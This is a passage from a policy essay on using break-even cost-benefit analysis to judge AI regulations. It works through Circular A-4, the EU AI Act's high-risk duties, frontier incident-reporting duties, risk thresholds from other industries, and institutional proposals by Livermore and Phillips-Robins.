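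A draft revision in April 2023 went further on disasters, with a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule that involves catastrophic risk could impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote but wanted firmer instructions. They asked the government to state that disasters with a very low probability count, because agencies were supposed to cover effects that were "important" and "likely", and such disasters might not seem likely. They also asked it to set a minimum number of years that every analysis must cover.

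They also praised Britain's Treasury for including catastrophic risk in its discount rate. This raises the rate, because a catastrophe might wipe out a project's later benefits. That is sensible for a new road, but it reduces the value of a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe.

The final revision of Circular A-4, published in November 2023, directed agencies to put a summary table of important unpriced effects in a prominent place (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). It set the default discount rate at 2%, where the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. If a rule costs money now but the disaster it prevents is 30 years away, discounting at 7% multiplies the fall in probability needed to break even by 7.6, and discounting at 2% multiplies it by 1.8.

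The 2023 version also dropped the assumption that removing a risk is worth no more than the expected loss. It set risk aversion at 1.4, on the same scale as η in Weitzman's formula. At that value, a person facing a 1% chance of losing half their income would pay about 0.8% of it to remove the risk, although the expected loss is only 0.5%. The adjustment is much smaller when many people share a loss. If everyone in the EU, whose economy is worth roughly €18 trillion a year, bore an equal part of a €1 trillion loss, the adjustment would add only about 4% to the value of preventing it.

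The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but in February 2025 the White House rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text. The White House's list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no later change. American agencies are therefore still instructed to do break-even analysis, but the official manual contains less guidance on catastrophes than it did in 2024.

The European Commission's toolbox allows a break-even calculation but does not require one. When officials cannot price a benefit, they can compare options by cost per unit of protection or score them against several criteria. The toolbox also recommends sensitivity analysis, in which officials change an assumption to see how the result changes. Break-even analysis reverses this process, as officials start with the result they need and work out the assumption that would produce it. Officials could have added a break-even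 analysis to the AI Act's 2021 assessment without any change to the Commission's rules.

### The high-risk duties

The Commission's upper estimate for the AI Act's high-risk duties, including outside checks, was €600 million a year. If the duties' only benefit were to make a rare €100 billion disaster less likely, they would break even by lowering its yearly probability by 0.6 percentage points (€600 million ÷ €100 billion). For a €1 trillion disaster, they would need to lower it by 0.06 points.

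The annual probability of a disaster can fall by 0.6 percentage points only if it starts at 0.6% or higher, which is about one disaster every 167 years. At a starting probability of 0.6%, the duties would have to prevent every disaster. If they removed a tenth of the risk, the starting probability would have to be 6% a year. Few people expect hiring software or a faulty lift controller to cause a €100 billion disaster every 17 years, so tail risk alone is a weak argument for these duties.

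The duties mainly address ordinary harms, so a benefit entry should start with those. At the €3.5 million per life in the Commission's toolbox, the duties would break even if they prevented 171 deaths a year and did nothing else. If they instead prevented 50 deaths a year, worth €175 million, and 20,000 unfair rejections of job applicants, worth €200 million at an assumed €10,000 each, the reduced risk of rare disasters would have to account for only the remaining €225 million. That would require cutting the annual probability of a €100 billion loss by 0.225 percentage points, or of a €1 trillion loss by 0.0225 percentage points.

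Once the duties apply, researchers could check the first two figures by comparing accident reports and hiring decisions from before and after. The third would remain a judgement, but it would account for less than half of the total.

### A reporting duty for frontier developers

If ten frontier developers each spent €2 million a year to comply with a duty to report incidents and test results, the total would be €20 million a year. These figures are illustrative, since actual spending depends on how much testing the law requires and how much developers would do anyway. At €20 million a year, the duty would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a €100 billion disaster by 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000), or of a €1 trillion disaster by 0.002 percentage points (1 in 50,000).

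Dividing the required fall in probability by the probability of the disaster without the rule gives the share of the risk that the rule must remove to break even. This share is more informative to a reviewer than the fall alone, which looks tiny and can make any cheap rule seem worthwhile.

| Rule and size of disaster | Required fall per year | Share of risk to remove if the yearly chance is 1 in 100 | If it is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
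|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, €100 billion | 0.6 points | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| High-risk duties, €1 trillion | 0.06 points | 6% | 60% | Impossible |
| Reporting duty, €100 billion | 0.02 points | 2% | 20% | Impossible |
| Reporting duty, €1 trillion | 0.002 points | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

"Impossible" means that the rule would have to remove more risk than exists. In those cases the reviewer can reject the claim that disaster prevention alone justifies the rule, even without knowing how well the rule works.

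### Adding the innovation that a rule prevents

The threshold so far includes only what firms spend on compliance. To include products that arrive late or never, the official adds their value to the yearly cost before dividing by the loss.

The Commission forecasts €65 billion in yearly AI investment, and we assume that 10% of it goes into high-risk systems. If the high-risk duties discouraged 5% of that €6.5 billion, firms would invest €325 million less a year. If each of those euros would have brought society €2 more than it cost, the loss is €650 million a year, slightly more than the cost of compliance. To break even, the duties would then have to cut the yearly probability of a €100 billion disaster by 1.25 percentage points instead of 0.6. Both the 5% and the €2 are assumptions, and a company that opposed the duties could reasonably argue for higher figures.

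Delay can matter far more for the reporting duty because its paperwork costs so little. Suppose each year's new frontier models bring the EU benefits of €20 billion a year, and the duty holds up their release by one week. The delay costs €20 billion × 7 ÷ 365 = €384 million, 19 times as much as the reports. If a €1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the duty must then remove 40% of that risk to break even, up from 2% without the delay.

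This is a strong reason to write the duty so that it doesn't delay a model's release. California requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases a model, so the developer can write the report while finishing its tests. A law that made the developer wait for an official's reply would have almost the same SCM cost, but its break-even threshold could be many times higher.

### Judging whether the required fall is plausible

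A reviewer who has to decide whether a reporting duty could remove 2% of a risk can split the question into steps:

share removed = share of disasters with a reportable warning × share of warnings reported × share that officials understand in time × share in which they can prevent the disaster

If the four values are 50%, 60%, 40% and 25%, the duty removes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 3% of the risk. That is enough to break even for a €1 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, if the duty causes no delay, but a €100 billion disaster with the same chance requires 20%.

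The values are guesses, but a reviewer can find evidence for or against some of them. The disclosures of July 2026 show that warnings occur and that one company's report can help another. New York's law on hiring tools shows that compliance can be very poor. If developers reported only 5% of warnings, the duty would remove 0.25% of the risk and fail to break even in both cases. Inspectors can also count how many incident reports an authority reads and how many lead it to act.

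The reviewer must then deduct the reports that developers would have disclosed voluntarily. If those are half of the useful reports, the duty removes 1.5% of the risk instead of 3%, which is below the 2% break-even threshold. The threshold should also fall, however, because some of the cost comes from reports that firms would have written anyway.

The measured effects of other laws also help to judge whether the result is realistic. American laws that make companies disclose data breaches appear to have reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. Identity theft is a different problem, but the finding suggests that a disclosure law could plausibly remove a few per cent of a risk, and that a proposal which must remove 20% or 40% to break even should come with exceptional evidence.

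Some critics think that all such figures are invented. According to Carpenter and colleagues, analysts of frontier AI cannot even list all the events whose probabilities they would need. Phillips-Robins describes an older version from John Maynard Keynes, who held that some future events have no calculable probability. The philosopher Jon Elster made the same point by saying that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no one would act on it.

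Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator who does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk, just as New Yorkers who take the subway assume that a terrorist attack is unlikely. Officials therefore have to judge the risk whether or not they regulate, but their judgement may still be wrong.

Break-even analysis relies less on that judgement than a full estimate does, because the official needs to know only which side of the threshold the true value is likely to be on. If the required share is 0.2%, both optimists and pessimists may agree that the duty is worth having. If the required share is 2% and the reviewer's own estimate is 3%, the two are too close for the calculation to settle the matter. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers should deal with AI risks now even though they are hard to quantify. An official facing such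 risks can produce a break-even figure immediately.

### When the assumed loss can justify any rule

An agency that wants a rule approved can assume a bigger disaster. The forecasters with the best records gave the lower estimates in the 2022 tournament, and they put the chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity at about 1 in 3,700 a year. If AI killed 10% of the EU's 450 million people, the loss at €3.5 million per life would be about €158 trillion. The €20 million reporting duty would break even if it lowered the yearly probability by 1 in 8 million, roughly one part in 2,100 of the estimated risk. Almost any reporting form, even a badly designed one, would pass that test.

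If the duty instead raised the probability by 1 in 8 million, the harm would be as large as the hoped-for benefit. The arithmetic cannot show whether the harm or the benefit is more likely, so Phillips-Robins would amend Circular A-4 to require both the numbers and a plain explanation of how such a rule works.

A central government office could also set two or three disaster sizes for all agencies to use, such as €10 billion, €100 billion and €1 trillion. An agency could then not enlarge the disaster to justify a weak rule, and a ministry bent on deregulation could not shrink it. Officials should report losses on the scale of human extinction separately, so that they do not dwarf the other entries in the table.

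Agencies can also game the method by counting the same protection repeatedly. If they credit each of ten rules with removing 20% of the same risk, they have claimed to remove 200% of it. A reviewer who keeps a running total for each kind of disaster would notice when the total exceeded 100%.

### Ranges, scenarios and limits from other industries

Instead of a threshold, officials could publish a range for the benefit and say how confident they are in it. Suppose they are 80% confident that the yearly chance of a €1 trillion disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and think a duty would remove 3% of that chance. The benefit is then between €300,000 and €30 million a year, a range that includes the duty's €20 million cost. The range is more informative than a blank entry, but an average would help a minister decide whether to impose the duty. If the probability is spread evenly across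 the range on a logarithmic scale, its average is about 1 in 4,700 and the benefit is about €6.4 million a year, so the duty would not be worth its cost on these figures.

Scenario tables make it easier to see what a rule would do. The underwriters' example, which covered recorded incidents, a grid attack and an engineered epidemic, gave an expected loss of €180 million a year. A €20 million reporting duty would have to remove 11% of that loss to break even, and a reviewer could ask of each scenario whether a report would have arrived in time. Reports seem more useful against runaway agents, whose developers may notice early signs, than against an epidemic planned by someone using a stolen model. However, the table can cover only disasters someone has imagined, and a scenario takes far longer to write and price than a break-even calculation.

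Officials could borrow limits on acceptable risk from other industries. Aircraft designers must show that any failure that would destroy an airliner can be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats the risk of an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. California's AI law counts incidents of about that size as catastrophic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants a nuclear plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, an increase of about 1 in 2 million a year.

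On the tournament's lower forecast, an average person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is at least 10% of 1 in 3,700, or 1 in 37,000, which is about 54 times the nuclear goal. Anyone who accepts both figures should conclude that the danger is too high by the nuclear industry's standards, and they can do so without putting a monetary value on lives or lost output.

But aviation and nuclear engineers can test components and calculate how often a system will fail. AI developers have no agreed way to show that a model meets a limit of 1 in 2 million, and a law that required it would either ban frontier models or encourage developers to produce meaningless calculations. A limit also doesn't measure what society gains from the technology or show which rule to adopt. The British regulator handles the choice of rule by requiring firms to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly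 disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a break-even table, that would mean approving a rule even if it fell somewhat short of the threshold.

The cheapest reform would apply to burden reduction. A government could decide that no department may report a saving without stating, next to it, what protection the change removes. The Commission's toolbox already tells officials to consider benefits when they estimate savings, so the new part would be to put both in the published table. Where officials had no estimate of the protection, they would give the break-even figure. For the Digital Omnibus on AI, two of the rows would have looked like this:

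| Proposed change | Saving per year | Protection removed | The change is a net loss if the duty would have prevented more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | Inspectors lose their list of systems that providers consider exempt | One death every 24 years, or equivalent harm |
| Delay the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | Required checks start up to 16 months later | 19–58 deaths a year, or equivalent harm |

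Judging by the first row, the register looks worth its cost, since a single wrongly exempted medical or industrial system could cause the break-even amount of harm. The delay in the second row looks more defensible than the first change, though 19 deaths a year is not many for systems used throughout the EU. Neither row proves that the Commission was wrong, but legislators who saw them alongside the published table of savings would have had reason to ask whether the harm could outweigh those savings.

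A department could fill the new column with vague phrases, as officials often do with unpriced benefits. The last column is harder to evade because it is calculated from the saving. But a department that inflates the saving also raises the amount of protection the duty would have to provide to be worth keeping, which makes abolition look better. Someone outside the department therefore has to check the savings too.

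### Who should do the analysis

Better calculations do not help when no agency proposes a rule. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that this is the main reason American cost-benefit analysis has done little about catastrophes. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews major federal rules for the president, normally waits for an agency to propose a rule and then examines its costs and benefits. This review can restrain an agency that regulates too much. But catastrophic risks are more likely to grow because agencies do nothing, and nobody has to publish an analysis of a decision not to act.

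Livermore gives several reasons why agencies neglect these risks. Political careers are short compared with the intervals between disasters. An asteroid strike with a chance of one in a million each year has about a 5% chance of happening within 50,000 years, but it hardly seems worth a minister's time in any one term of office. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have not been born, so they cannot vote. People also avoid thinking about dangers that frighten them or seem beyond their control, although films and news reports can make some risks seem larger than they are.

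Livermore proposes that the president order a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Each agency would submit a plan for identifying the risks within its field. A working group led by OIRA would take public comments and recommend new rules, research funding or legislation within 300 days. It would have to choose measures whose benefits exceed their costs. Livermore warns against a precautionary standard because OIRA usually aims to maximise net benefits, and people might see a review with a different aim as outside its remit.

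OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent agencies about a dozen public letters urging them to act, including one that helped bring about trans fat labelling on food. Under President Obama, it made agencies review their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that promised billions of dollars in savings. Livermore admits it is hard to tell whether this was the best use of the agencies' time, since they may have put off more valuable work. Most of the successes also involved familiar problems for which agencies had data, so they are limited evidence that OIRA could price an AI disaster.

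Phillips-Robins would rely more on the agencies. An executive order would require each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan on the catastrophic risks in its field. The plan would include expert estimates of the probability and size of the risks, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for reducing the risks. Non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of such risks and not to ignore one merely because its probability is below some arbitrary limit.

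Yearly plans would let outsiders compare estimates from year to year, which a single review would not. However, Phillips-Robins notes that agencies already have to send OIRA annual plans of their regulatory work, and that this has become a routine with little influence on what they do. The new plans could end up the same way unless someone with authority over budgets or rules had to respond to them.

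Both proposals also target larger disasters than most AI laws do. Phillips-Robins reserves the word "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, and Livermore for those that threaten a nation's survival. An AI-assisted attack that did €100 billion of damage and killed a few hundred people would meet neither definition, although the evidence about such attacks is better and the break-even calculation is easier to check. A review of AI rules should include attacks of this size.

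In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the assessments that officials send it and, like OIRA, does not choose their subjects. The AI Office is the obvious body to supply estimates, because developers must report serious incidents to it, but it also enforces the rules and would benefit if they looked valuable. A safer arrangement would be for the AI Office to provide the evidence and the Board to check the thresholds, using disaster sizes that neither had chosen for that case.

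All of this analysis takes staff and money. Livermore describes OIRA as badly understaffed and thinks the review should go ahead only if Congress provides extra money. Winter and colleagues want the government to treat any rule that might raise or lower a catastrophic risk as significant enough for full review, even if the rule is otherwise minor. Because AI is so widely used, that could cover a very large number of rules. Slow reviews would mostly delay new safeguards, since an agency doesn't need a review to leave things as they are.

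Officials can limit the work by starting with a break-even table, which takes a few hours once they have estimated a rule's cost. It would fit in the short analysis that the Commission now promises within three months for its most urgent proposals. If a rule would have to remove only 0.2% of a risk to break even, or more than 100%, they can usually stop there. They should save scenarios and expert panels for rules whose break-even risk reduction is close to what such rules can plausibly achieve, and spend in proportion to the stakes. A €1 million study makes little sense for a €148,500 saving, but it could be worthwhile for duties that cost €600 million a year.
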